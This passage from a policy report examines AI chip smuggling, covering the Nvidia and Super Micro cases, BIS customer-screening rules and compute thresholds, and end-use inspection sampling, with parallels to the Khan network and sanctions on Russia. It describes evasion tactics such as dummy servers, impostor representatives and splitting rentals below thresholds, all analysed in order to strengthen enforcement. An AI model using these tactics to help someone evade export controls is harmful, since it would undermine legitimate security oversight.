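English tried again in April 2024, allegedly with a second Thai company, an order for 500 servers and another signed certificate. That order failed too. (CRN describes it as 500 GPUs, which would fit in about 63 servers with eight GPUs each.)

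Nvidia told CRN that the case showed "our due diligence process works well." The men received no GPUs from the company, which supports that claim. But they had also made the seller's job easier by adding a Hong Kong businessman to a conversation about Thailand. A smuggler with a cooperative employee at the Thai company, and someone there to answer the manufacturer's questions, might have done better. Prosecutors allege roughly this in the main Super Micro case, along with help from insiders.

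The signed certificates did not stop either order. If the server company had relied on the first one, it could have shipped all 600 restricted servers. A certificate is more useful afterward, because it records a specific false statement and the name of the person who signed it. Having to sign one may also deter a middleman who has a business to lose. According to CRN, English himself wrote to the others that he wanted written assurance that nothing illegal was going on.

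A refusal also stops only one order. English could return within months under another company's name, and he could have gone to a different seller that knew nothing about the first attempt. BIS learned of the plan from an anonymous email with screenshots, and the arrests came about two years later. If sellers had to report suspicious orders they refused, BIS could warn other sellers. Those reports would include some honest buyers, who would need a way to see and correct what sellers had written about them.

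### The criticism of Nvidia in autumn 2026

Nvidia's defense of its checks became harder to sustain later in the year. Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse*, reported in October that American officials had pointed to gaps in the company's due diligence. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned whether Nvidia had knowingly sold GPUs to shell companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Treasury Secretary questions whether Nvidia knowingly sold AI GPUs*. Bessent also wanted to know who had overseen the company's export controls, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia has until November 25 to explain suspicions about chips* (2026).

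The House Foreign Affairs Committee said that Nvidia had sold at least 879,000 AI chips to companies linked to the Chinese military (Appel, 2026, *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales*). That is more than most estimates of the number of chips smuggled, but the Commerce Department had approved the sales, so they are evidence about the government's licensing decisions at least as much as about Nvidia's checks.

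Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company, is a more direct test. Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025, but Bloomberg found that the company imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after that (Stanciuc 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). At $31,000 each, that would be about 25,000 chips. If both accounts are right, Megaspeed presumably got the chips from other sellers or from orders already on their way. One company's refusal to sell has little effect if its distributors and server builders keep supplying the same customer.

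Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions from the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (quoted in Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). A year earlier he had said there was no evidence of diversion. Senator Warren accused him of risking national security for profit (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

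In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) announced a chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence and a board committee on national security and export controls. He argued that no company could stop smuggling alone. He also wrote that, to his knowledge, Nvidia had not supplied restricted chips to any buyer it thought was sending them to China or planned to, and that he had not suspected Megaspeed of this.

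That denial doesn't rule out that Nvidia had "knowledge" under BIS's standard, which does not depend only on belief. If Nvidia's staff saw red flags in Megaspeed's orders, couldn't explain them and shipped anyway, the company could have met that standard even if its managers trusted the customer. Investigators haven't published enough to settle this.

The new posts could give compliance staff more authority, but Super Micro already had a compliance department when two of its managers allegedly bypassed it. The senators also asked about Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Huang denies giving her confidential information. But employees may hesitate to refuse a customer with personal ties to their chief executive, which is a good reason for someone outside the company to review its largest accounts.

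### From cloud proposals to the November rule

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed similar know-your-customer duties for cloud providers in 2023. That October, President Biden's executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to propose rules for American cloud companies. The department's January 2024 proposal would have required these companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report certain large training runs. Heim and colleagues developed the idea further in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). Avellar and Grunewald follow that paper's method for measuring how much computing power each customer has used.

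These proposals were mainly meant to show the government who was training powerful models. Later rules used customer checks to close a gap in export controls. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included a red flag for American cloud companies that train an advanced model for a foreign company's American subsidiary and then hand over the finished model. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that buyers in some transactions also had to promise not to transfer chips outside a list of 18 allied countries and territories, and that renting them out over the internet counted as a transfer.

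The Trump administration didn't enforce the Diffusion Rule, but it took up the idea of customer screening in its own policy on selling H200s to China. The January 2026 rule requires Chinese recipients to screen their customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). For ten months, Chinese data centers with H200s therefore had a clearer duty to check their remote users than Malaysian ones did.

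Chinese companies could also buy chips through foreign subsidiaries. The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* reports that officials feared companies had done so legally. New guidance was meant to close the loophole, but FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, pointed out in June that the guidance did not require chip producers to check whether orders were going to such subsidiaries.

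The November rule goes much further. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence" on customers, including checking whether anyone in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, such as China, has direct or indirect ownership. It also requires a license to supply AI chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or a D:5 country. A foreign subsidiary counts if the company at the top of its ownership chain is headquartered in one of those places.

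The rule also covers data centers that already have their chips. Morrison Foerster explains that if a data center later starts renting significant computing power to Chinese companies, its owner or operator needs a license, even if it had no part in the original export. The exporter isn't expected to foresee the change, and the duty moves to the owner or operator, which is best able to see it.

Data centers that were already providing this much access before the rule have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to get a license if they want to continue. BIS will review applications case by case. Data centers that continue without a license may "face future export restrictions," a serious threat to a company that needs new chips every year. Nvidia has already warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits, according to *Nvidia warns customers of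 new US rule* (Morales, 2026).

### How much computing power is "significant"

The threshold is 12,000,000 TPP, which doesn't mean much until it is converted into chips. BIS's own figures give a way to do so. The AI Diffusion Rule set a country quota of 790,000,000 TPP, which the law firm Perkins Coie equates to roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs:

790,000,000 / 50,000 = 15,800 TPP per GPU

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 GPUs

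An H200 also scores about 15,800, so the two figures agree. The threshold equals about 95 servers with eight H200s each, or roughly $24 million of chips at $31,000 apiece. Only about 570 chips would reach the threshold if each scored 21,000 TPP, the limit for chips that BIS will consider for sale to China.

The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is a lot of computing power for most businesses but very little for a leading AI laboratory. Dividing it by 16, for the 16-bit numbers common in training, gives 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. A customer that trained a model for 90 days and kept the chips 40% busy would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Biden's 2023 order set its main reporting threshold for AI models at 10²⁶ operations, which the same customer would need more than ten years to reach. The rule therefore covers customers with far less computing power than the largest training runs use,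 though a Chinese company could still train or run useful models while staying below the threshold.

The threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers," which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. It seems to count the chips rented by all Chinese customers there together, so 80 companies renting ten H200s each would exceed it. The examples below assume that the provider knows the facts and that all the chips are H200s.

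| What a data center outside China provides | Does the remote access rule require a license? |
|---|---|
| 500 chips to a Chinese AI developer | No |
| 500 chips at each of two linked data centers to that developer | Yes |
| 500 chips at each of two unconnected data centers to that developer | No |
| 1,000 chips to the Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes |
| 1,000 chips to a Singaporean company that rents them on to a Chinese one | Yes |
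| 1,000 chips to a Chinese retailer for recommending products | No |

The third case is a clear weakness. A developer could rent 700 chips from each of ten unrelated providers, 7,000 in total, without crossing the threshold at any of them. The developer would struggle to use them together for one training run over ordinary internet connections, but could fairly easily use them to run separate experiments or serve a finished model.

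BIS considers commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts to show people, a lower security risk. The exemption for these systems is also difficult to police, because the same GPUs can run a recommender during the day and train a language model at night. A provider that respects its customers' privacy may not know which they are doing, and power use or network traffic would be only clues.

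An indirect cloud customer is like a chip buyer who goes through a reseller. In the fifth case, the data center operator sees the Singaporean company's name and payments but may not know who uses the chips. The operator still has an advantage over a chip seller, because it can see when and from where people connect, ask new questions, and cut off access if the answers are unsatisfactory.

### Customers in many countries

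The spread of buyers and cloud companies makes customer checks harder, mainly because the records that would reveal a false customer are in different places. Where a server is assembled does not affect these checks, so a false customer is no harder to spot if the plant is in Mexico than if it is in Taiwan.

Some company registers let anyone see who owns a company, while others list only its directors or restrict access. An owner can hold the customer through a company registered in a more secretive country, so that a search in Malaysia finds only the intermediate company's name. Avellar and Grunewald recommend auditors with local expertise, partly because customers can falsify the copies of registry documents they provide. C4ADS found that China has obtained restricted chips by exploiting poor coordination between jurisdictions.

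Sharing records would help cloud providers catch a customer that splits its rentals among them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a system like the one American banks use to share signs of fraud. But privacy and confidentiality laws may prevent a provider in one country from sending a customer's file to a competitor in another, or to the American government. Governments don't always share information either. Singapore asked for American help with its Megaspeed inquiry in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance," according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

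A few companies own most of the world's rented computing power, and they already record how many GPUs each customer uses so they can bill for them. Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers calculate each customer's total use from allocation logs, check it against the bills, and report the results to BIS or an approved auditor twice a year. These reports would show how much computing power a customer used, but checking who owns the customer would still require a separate process.

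Know-your-customer coverage is likely to be good at Microsoft or Google and weaker at smaller cloud companies in Asia, some of which will have more than 760 advanced GPUs but no compliance department. If a smuggler ran one of these companies, as prosecutors imply was possible with Megaspeed, the smuggler would be responsible for checking its customers.

### Direct sales, audits and liability

Nvidia and the server builders could sell only to known data center operators, at least in countries with a high risk of diversion. This would remove resellers who hide who is using the chips. Large cloud companies would hardly be affected, but a university that wants two servers may be too small for Nvidia to deal with and would have to rent from a cloud instead. Dealers in the host country would lose business, and the country would depend more on a few large clouds, many of them American. Direct selling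 also wouldn't stop a known operator from lying, and Megaspeed was one of Nvidia's own customers.

Accredited audits would leave the resellers in place but check their work. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS approve outside auditors to review a seller's customer files whenever a buyer's orders over 12 months exceed a set number of chips. Software would compare the auditors' reports with licenses and shipping records, and flag large customers with no report. This should catch a seller that skipped its checks or ignored red flags. No accreditation system exists yet, and a seller that chose and paid its own auditor might look for a lenient one. Prosecutors allege that the Super Micro conspirators arranged for a lenient auditor.

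An audit costs about the same whatever the size of the order. If one costs $20,000, it would add almost 7% to the price of a single $300,000 server but less than 0.1% to the price of 100 servers. Requiring audits only above a minimum order size would spare small buyers, but the minimum shouldn't be too high. The AI Diffusion Rule let each recipient have up to 26,900,000 TPP a year under a simpler procedure, according to Faegre Drinker. That is about 1,700 H200s, more than four times the number of GPUs in the two completed Tampa shipments.

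Heavier liability for resellers would need no new auditors, but the fines would have to be very large. Smuggled chips can sell in China for one and a half to two times the normal price, so diverting a $10 million order could bring in an extra $5 million to $10 million. If the authorities catch a quarter of diverted orders, as Epoch AI guesses, a fine would have to exceed $20 million to $40 million to make the average attempt unprofitable, which is more than a small reseller could pay.

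Distributors and server builders have assets to lose, so making them liable for failing to check a reseller's customers would put the burden on companies that can bear it. A letter on the Senate Banking Committee website argues that Nvidia already can't outsource its due diligence. If suppliers could avoid liability by completing an approved audit of a customer, they would have less reason to turn away unfamiliar buyers. A small buyer that passed could show the report to its next supplier instead of paying for another audit.

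## Inspections and the staff to carry them out

Buyers can forge documents, and a chip that misses a location check may just be unplugged, so officials sometimes have to inspect in person. BIS calls these visits end-use checks. It conducts some before deciding on a license and most after the goods have arrived. An inspector can open a server and test it, but BIS has few inspectors, and they need permission to enter the site.

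### How an end-use check runs

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which studied checks from fiscal 2022 and 2023, found that BIS specialists chose shipments to check by searching millions of shipping records largely by hand, with no standard method. One looked at shipments up to 12 months old, while another went back five years, by which time an AI server sent to China would have done most of its useful work.

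BIS then notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and an officer arranges the visit with the American embassy and the host government. The officer can't force entry to a foreign data center. If the company refuses, or the officer can't get in or find the company, the check is rated "unverified." Asking for consent also gives a dishonest company time to prepare. Avellar and Grunewald would allow unannounced inspections, but host governments would presumably have to agree to them in advance.

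Before the visit, the specialist asks the exporter for the license, the invoice and the shipping papers. For a data center, Avellar and Grunewald would add a stock list with serial numbers, a map of the racks and a log of what arrived. The inspectors would pick chips from the list at random, find them and check their serial numbers against the list.

A matching serial number on a label is weak evidence, so inspectors should also check that the machine works. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen, then powering on the chip and verifying its identity with its secret key. Belfield would also have inspectors check any location-tracking feature for tampering.

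If the goods are missing or misused, the officer recommends an "unfavorable" rating. The specialist should then open an investigative lead and put the parties on a watch list, which flags their future license applications for closer screening. Parties to an unverified check also go on the watch list, and BIS may name them on its public Unverified List.

BIS doesn't always take these steps. The auditors found no lead for 7 of 38 unfavorable checks. In 15 of 94 unverified checks, specialists had not put the party on the watch list, and in another 19 they did so only after the auditors asked. They added one party 706 days after its check had closed.

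A fine may not deter the next smuggler either. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, Peters (2026) told Congress that the maximum financial penalty is the greater of about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction. For a diverted order of $10 million, the maximum is $20 million, only the bottom of the range estimated earlier for an effective fine.

### Officers, money and sites

Peters runs enforcement at BIS, and his superior, Jeffrey Kessler, has asked Congress for a much larger staff. The figures below come from Kessler's *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), except the total budget, which comes from Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement*.

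| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total BIS budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials posted abroad | 25 | 65 |

The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026) would provide the full $450 million, but BIS doesn't have the money yet. In September, Congress passed a stopgap that lasts until December 11, according to Smith's *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* holds agencies to their fiscal 2026 rates in the meantime.

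The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Officers posted abroad made about 88% of them, or roughly 1,620. There were only 12 such officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Each therefore averaged about 135 checks a year, and would have had about six countries to cover if the 12 were responsible for all 73. With 25 officers the average would fall to about three countries, and with 65 to about one.

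These checks cover every kind of product that BIS controls, so AI chips get only some of them. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 174 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2024, against 1.79 million exports, or about one check per 10,000 exports. BIS objected to a similar comparison in the earlier audit because most American exports are outside its jurisdiction and many of the rest, such as farm goods, carry little risk. The objection is fair, and a better measure would be the share of AI chip sites that an officer visits each year.

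Nobody has published a reliable count of those sites. If each official abroad makes 135 checks a year and a fifth of those checks go to AI chips, 25 officials could visit about 340 sites twice a year, and 65 officials could visit about 880.

Both figures are probably too high. If an inspector needs five minutes to find and test each chip, a sample of 200 takes almost 17 hours, much longer than a visit to check that one machine tool is where it should be.

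### How many chips an inspector has to check

Inspectors don't need to look at every chip in a large data center. Suppose that 1% of the chips on the stock list are missing. A chip picked at random is present 99% of the time, so the chance that 200 picks all turn out to be present is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The chance of finding at least one gap is therefore:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

This hardly depends on the size of the site, as long as the site is much larger than the sample. Checking 200 chips works about as well at a site with 100,000 chips as at one with 20,000.

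Disguised gaps are harder to find. If the owner has replaced half the missing chips with dummies that fool the inspector, only 0.5% of the picks reveal a problem:

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The inspector could make up for the dummies with a larger sample. Finding at least one gap with 95% probability takes about 300 picks without dummies and about 600 if dummies cover half the gaps.

One mismatch doesn't prove diversion, though. An honest operator with 100,000 chips might have 250 unreported replacements, as in the earlier registry example. A sample of 200 chips would then include at least one mismatch about 39% of the time. Inspectors would have to ask for the repair records and perhaps draw a second sample before accusing anyone.

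The cost of inspection changes a great deal when the same chips are spread across many sites. The table compares one site with 50 smaller ones, at an assumed $5,000 per visit for travel and staff time.

| | One site with 100,000 chips | 50 sites with 2,000 chips each |
|---|---|---|
| Chips to check for an 87% chance of finding a 1% gap in the total | 200 | 200 |
| Sites that a random sample of this size would include | 1 | About 49 |
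| Cost of the visits | $5,000 | About $245,000 |
| Chips to check for an 87% chance of finding a 1% gap at any given site | 200 | About 190 at each site, or 9,500 in all |

The random sample averages only four chips per site, but inspectors still have to travel to nearly every site. If the 50 sites are in ten countries, BIS also has to ask ten governments for permission.

BIS could save money by visiting ten of the 50 sites and checking 20 chips at each. If every site were missing 1% of its chips, this would detect at least one missing chip 87% of the time. But a smuggler could take all 1,000 missing chips from a single site, leaving it half empty. A visit to that site would expose the theft, but ten random visits would include it only 20% of the time. Inspectors could improve their odds by visiting suspicious sites first, as long as smugglers couldn't predict which sites would look suspicious.

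### When the site is staged

Inspecting more servers doesn't help if the inspection can't distinguish dummies from real ones. In the Super Micro case, inspectors who read all 2,107 labels at Company-1's storage sites would have found nothing wrong, but they could have exposed the alleged scheme by switching on a few servers. If only a quarter of the servers had been dummies, a random sample of ten would have included at least one about 94% of the time.

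A smuggler might respond by filling the racks with cheap servers that do switch on, so the chip should also sign a message with its key. A storage warehouse may not have enough power for the test, so inspectors might have to bring equipment or take a few servers elsewhere.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend that companies submit their representatives' names and credentials before a visit, so that inspectors can compare them on arrival. This may not catch someone like the alleged impostor from the law firm, because a company willing to invent a legal assistant can submit the invented name in advance. Inspectors would do better to call the law firm on a number they have found themselves and ask whether the person works there.

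The stock list has the same weakness if only the inspected company wrote it. BIS has its own figures from license applications and export filings, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that these add up past shipments and don't show what is in the building now. American rules require stock logs and twice-yearly reports only from data centers in the Data Center Validated End User preapproval program. For other sites, inspectors could at least get the serial numbers from the manufacturer, which knows what it shipped and has less reason to hide a later resale.

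The alleged inspection in the Keelung case took place before the servers arrived and concerned whether Flying Tiger had room for them, so testing hardware would not have helped. Inspectors could have asked the data center directly about the lease and the power supply, and returned after delivery. Only 54 of BIS's 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025 came before a license decision. The new license requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and the other three countries gives BIS a reason to make many more of these early visits, when there are no chips to test. If they take officers away from later visits, BIS will have better evidence about buildings but worse evidence about chips.

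### Cameras, returned chips, auditors and customs officers

Several methods could reduce the number of trips. Nobody has decided who would pay for most of them, so the table lists the most likely payer.

| Method | Who would pay | Who can refuse | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS visit | American taxpayers | Host government or site owner | The Commerce Department also promotes American exports |
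| Video inspection | Site owner for the cameras, BIS or an auditor for the reviewers | Site owner, or a host government that bars the video link | The owner's staff install or carry the camera |
| Random return request | Chip owner for removal and shipping, the US government for storage and testing | Chip owner, or a host government that blocks the program | The owner packs the box |
| Accredited private auditor | Exporter or its customer | Site owner, or a host government that bars the audit | The auditor wants to be hired again |
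| Check by host customs | Host government | Host government | The host country earns money from the trade |

BIS could make consent a condition of a license, though a front company may not mind losing access to future chips.

Video inspection can use fixed cameras or a guided tour. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, already monitors nuclear material with cameras in housings that reveal tampering. For chips, Avellar and Grunewald propose placing each camera in view of another, which would record anyone who interferes with it. On a guided tour, an employee carries the camera while the auditor chooses which racks to open and sometimes asks the employee to hold up a code to show that the video is live.

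A site could still use AI to generate fake video in real time, and Avellar and Grunewald rate both kinds of video inspection as less effective than a visit. Even genuine video shows only what equipment looks like, which isn't enough to identify dummies like the alleged ones. Video is more useful for detecting the removal of racks between visits. Fixed cameras make sense for a data center with thousands of chips but would be expensive for a room with 16.

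Random return requests, the mail-in checks that Avellar and Grunewald propose, suit small sites much better. In the example above, they would replace about 49 inspection trips with 200 parcels. Owners would have to use an established carrier such as FedEx or DHL to make the parcel's origin harder to fake. BIS could lend owners spare chips in the meantime.

The method needs a current ownership list so that BIS knows where to send each request. The receiving office also needs secure storage and trained staff, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. Newer hardware is more awkward to return, because an owner proving the location of one GPU on a GB200 board would have to send the whole board, which is much larger and more valuable. For racks with boards like this, a remote check followed by a visit is probably better.

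Accredited auditors could do the same work as BIS inspectors, and an auditing firm with local staff would spend less on travel. A private auditor can also enter the customer's site under a contract with the customer, which may be easier to arrange than a visit by a foreign official. To keep companies from picking lenient auditors, BIS could assign the auditor, collect the fee itself, and repeat some audits.

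Repeat audits would need to be fairly common. If an auditor produced 100 reports, five of them false, and BIS repeated ten of the audits at random, it would have only about a 42% chance of checking at least one of the false reports. But losing its accreditation could ruin an auditing firm, so even that risk might keep most firms honest.

Host customs officers, unlike the others, can stop a box and open it before it leaves. The Malaysian seizures of mislabeled servers show how useful this can be for goods in transit, which location checks can't detect. The United States has sought more of this help through trade agreements. The Bureau of Industry and Security's annual report describes agreements that require several countries to align with American controls and coordinate on enforcement, but it gives no figures for any extra inspections that have followed.

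In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security threatened to penalize countries that tolerate evasion. The threat may lead a government to inspect more shipments, or give it a reason to play down what it finds. American officials would get better results if they also shared serial numbers and the names of suspicious buyers, because a customs officer with no leads has to search a great deal of ordinary electronics.

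### Is the shortage caused by dispersal or by money?

For known data centers, the shortage comes mainly from a lack of money. Visiting 1,000 foreign sites twice a year would cost $10 million at $5,000 a visit, or $40 million at a more cautious $20,000. The higher figure is about 9% of the budget that BIS has requested. Dispersal does raise the cost, since the visits would cost only a tenth as much if the same chips were in 100 large sites. But even $40 million is small next to the value of the chips, as it would buy only about 1,300 of them at $31,000 each.

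Kessler says BIS's enforcement resources are "spread too thin" and that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger." An agency head asking for money has a reason to say this, but BIS has few officers abroad, which supports his claim. Peters adds that enforcement cost $87 million in fiscal 2025 and brought in $192 million in penalties and more than $81 million in forfeitures. About half of the penalties came from one settlement, with the software company Cadence Design Systems, so the totals are a poor guide to how much another inspector would bring in.

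More money wouldn't fix everything, because BIS has managed some of its existing checks badly. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed 642 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong. It found that 99 were still open months or years later, and that officers had never carried out 23 of them. Managers learned of this from the audit. The case system sends no reminders, so supervisors had to look through the files one by one. A reminder system would presumably cost far less than 40 more officers abroad.

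The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reached a similar view of the staffing. Its *Export Controls* (2025) called for better workforce planning after a decade in which BIS's funding had roughly doubled. BIS also rejected the inspector general's recommendation that it work out how many high-risk shipments to check. It argued that a target would push officers to rush, and that the right number depends on changing priorities and on where officers can get access. A target for the number of visits could have that effect, but BIS could instead set a target for the chance of finding a gap of a given size, which would reward careful sampling. Without some such target, Congress can't tell whether 65 officials abroad would be enough.

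Some problems would remain even if BIS had a large, well-run staff. Inspectors can't visit a site they don't know about, and a reseller can move servers between small warehouses faster than an embassy can arrange a visit. Host governments can also refuse inspections. These difficulties come from dispersed distribution. Assembly plants add far fewer sites, each with a fixed address and thousands of chips, so an inspector can cover a new plant in Mexico or Thailand by checking one sample of chips on a single trip.

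## What controls on nuclear parts and on electronics for Russia show

Governments had trouble tracking sensitive goods through foreign factories and warehouses long before anyone proposed tracking AI chips. In the early 2000s, a nuclear smuggling network ordered centrifuge parts from a workshop in Malaysia, where the law didn't control them. That case resembles what people fear from dispersed assembly. Since 2022, Russia has bought much of its Western electronics through traders in other countries, which is a problem of dispersed distribution.

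### Shared lists, separate enforcement

Most controls on dual-use goods begin with a list that several governments agree on. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting countries, keeps lists of conventional arms and dual-use goods and technologies. The Nuclear Suppliers Group keeps similar lists of nuclear equipment and of ordinary industrial goods useful in making nuclear weapons. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, members adopt these lists by consensus and are bound by them politically but not legally. Each government then writes the lists into its own law, decides on license applications and polices its own exporters.

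Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement apply its measures at their "national discretion," the WTO notes, so two members can reach different decisions on whether to allow the sale of the same machine to the same buyer. No member can veto another's sale or review it in advance, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and China isn't a member.

Consensus also lets one country block changes to a list. Russia belongs to both groups. SIPRI reports that a Russian veto kept several items off the Wassenaar list, so a growing number of states and the European Union (EU) adopted controls on their own. The American controls on AI chips didn't come from Wassenaar either, so Singapore's commitments to these groups don't oblige it to enforce those controls.

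A country can have good trade-control laws and still be involved in smuggling. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Strategic Challenge* (2023) examined 31 countries that had played a role in supplying Russia, and many of them scored well on the institute's index of trade controls. This doesn't show that the laws are useless, because countries with advanced industries probably tend to have both better laws and more goods that Russia wants. But a regulator who judged a country's risk of diversion by its laws would often be wrong.

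### Centrifuge parts from a Malaysian workshop

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed to concentrate the form of uranium used in reactors and bombs. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment program, sold this technology to other countries through a network of middlemen. Libya ordered a plant with 10,000 centrifuges. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* estimates that the plant would have needed around 1 million parts.

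Some of the parts came from Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, in the Malaysian town of Shah Alam. Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) described the company as a machining business with about 30 permanent staff. Its customer was B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who worked with Khan. Tahir presented the order as parts for the oil and gas industry and sent a Swiss consultant, Urs Tinner, to set up the machines and advise on production. Tinner took back the drawings whenever the staff finished a component and said he was protecting trade secrets.

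According to the Taipei Times (2004), SCOPE built the factory to fill this order, under a $3.4 million contract with a Dubai company. The factory made 14 types of component, which SCOPE sent to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. The police found no document showing that SCOPE itself had exported anything to Libya. As with many diverted AI servers, the last delivery in the manufacturer's paperwork was an apparently lawful one to a buyer in a trading hub.

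Someone in Dubai relabeled the parts "used machinery" and loaded them onto a German-owned ship, the BBC China, according to a *New York Times* account quoted by OODA Loop. Officials searched the ship in the Italian port of Taranto on October 4, 2003, and removed five containers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION* describes the cargo as 1,000 centrifuges, but the police inventory lists only parts. Its entries add up to about 25,400 parts, including 2,208 casings, enough for roughly a fifth of the planned machines if each machine needed one. The inventory includes no rotors, the spinning tubes that enrich the uranium.

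The CIA discovered the shipment by penetrating the factory, and satellites followed it to Dubai. Customs officers would have had little chance of finding it unaided, because even specialists struggled to identify the parts. When the police showed photographs of them to Malaysia's nuclear licensing board, its experts couldn't confirm that they belonged to a centrifuge and said they would fit many industrial or household devices. Tahir also told the police that he had sent electrical cabinets and voltage regulators to Libya through Dubai two weeks after the seizure, and that nobody stopped them. He is the only source for this, but if it's true, the authorities failed to catch the next shipment even after intercepting the one they had been told about.

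The police concluded that SCOPE had broken no law. Malaysia's nuclear licensing act didn't cover such components, and the managers had believed they were making ordinary parts. The police also said that the aluminum, from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company, was not a controlled material. But a June 2002 invoice in the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* includes high-strength aluminum tubes for centrifuge rotors, which are on a nuclear-related control list. The police had some reason to present the business as innocent, since SCOPE's majority shareholder was the prime minister's son.

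Malaysia's weak controls certainly helped the network. Nobody there had to apply for a license, so no official had an occasion to ask why a Dubai trading company wanted thousands of precision aluminum parts. But it isn't clear that the network chose Malaysia for this reason. Dawn's *Khan network supplied n-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia* reports that the network picked each workshop for the component, materials and equipment involved, and Tahir had first planned to make these parts in Turkey.

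### Resolution 1540 and Malaysia's new law

In December 2003, Libya agreed to give up its weapons program, and the documents it handed over exposed much of the rest of Khan's network. In April 2004, the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 1540. President George W. Bush had called for such a resolution in September 2003, before the seizure, but the Khan case made the gap in the law hard to ignore.

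The resolution requires every state to control goods that could help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them. These controls must cover exports, transit, transshipment, reexports and end users. Unlike the Wassenaar list, the requirements are legally binding, including on countries that belong to none of the supplier groups. But the resolution requires only "appropriate effective" laws, and each government decides what that means. A Security Council committee collects national reports and arranges technical help, but it can't inspect ports or punish governments. Nearly every state has sent the committee at least one report, though these reports are better evidence that states have laws than that they enforce them.

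Malaysia passed its Strategic Trade Act in 2010, more than six years after the seizure at Taranto. The act covers the export, transshipment, transit and brokering of listed goods. A company like SCOPE would now need a permit to export a listed centrifuge part, and a middleman like Tahir could break Malaysian law by arranging the sale.

The evidence on how well Malaysia carries out the act is mixed. The act gave the government a legal basis for the 2025 AI chip permit, and customs officers have since seized mislabeled AI servers. But before the permit existed, at least two of the alleged American smuggling schemes sent chips through Malaysia. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), a quarterly series from the Kyiv School of Economics, shows that Malaysia also supplied Russia with bearings, optical parts and similar components. These monthly exports peaked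 at $20 million in August 2024 and were below $1 million in most months of 2025.

Those exports may have been lawful in Malaysia, which hasn't joined the countries that sanction Russia. The act gives Malaysian officials powers they lacked in 2003, but only over goods their government wants to control. For AI chips, the difficult step may be persuading a transit country to list them. Even a willing government can take years to pass a law if it doesn't have a suitable one.

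### How electronics reach Russia

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and several other countries banned the sale of many goods to Russia. They put the 50 types most useful to Russia's weapons makers on the Common High Priority List. Integrated circuits are in the first of the list's six tiers, and the other tiers include radio equipment, electronic components, bearings and computer-controlled machine tools.

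Direct sales of these goods from the sanctioning countries have almost disappeared, so most now arrive through other places. The ifo Institute, a German economic research center, estimates that Türkiye handled 36% of the European military components reaching Russia, mainland China 23%, Hong Kong 16% and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) 10% (De La Feld, 2026, *European weapons still reach Russia. More than a third pass through Turkey*). Together, these four handled 85% of the trade, and ifo concluded that evasion relies on "a limited number of transit routes."

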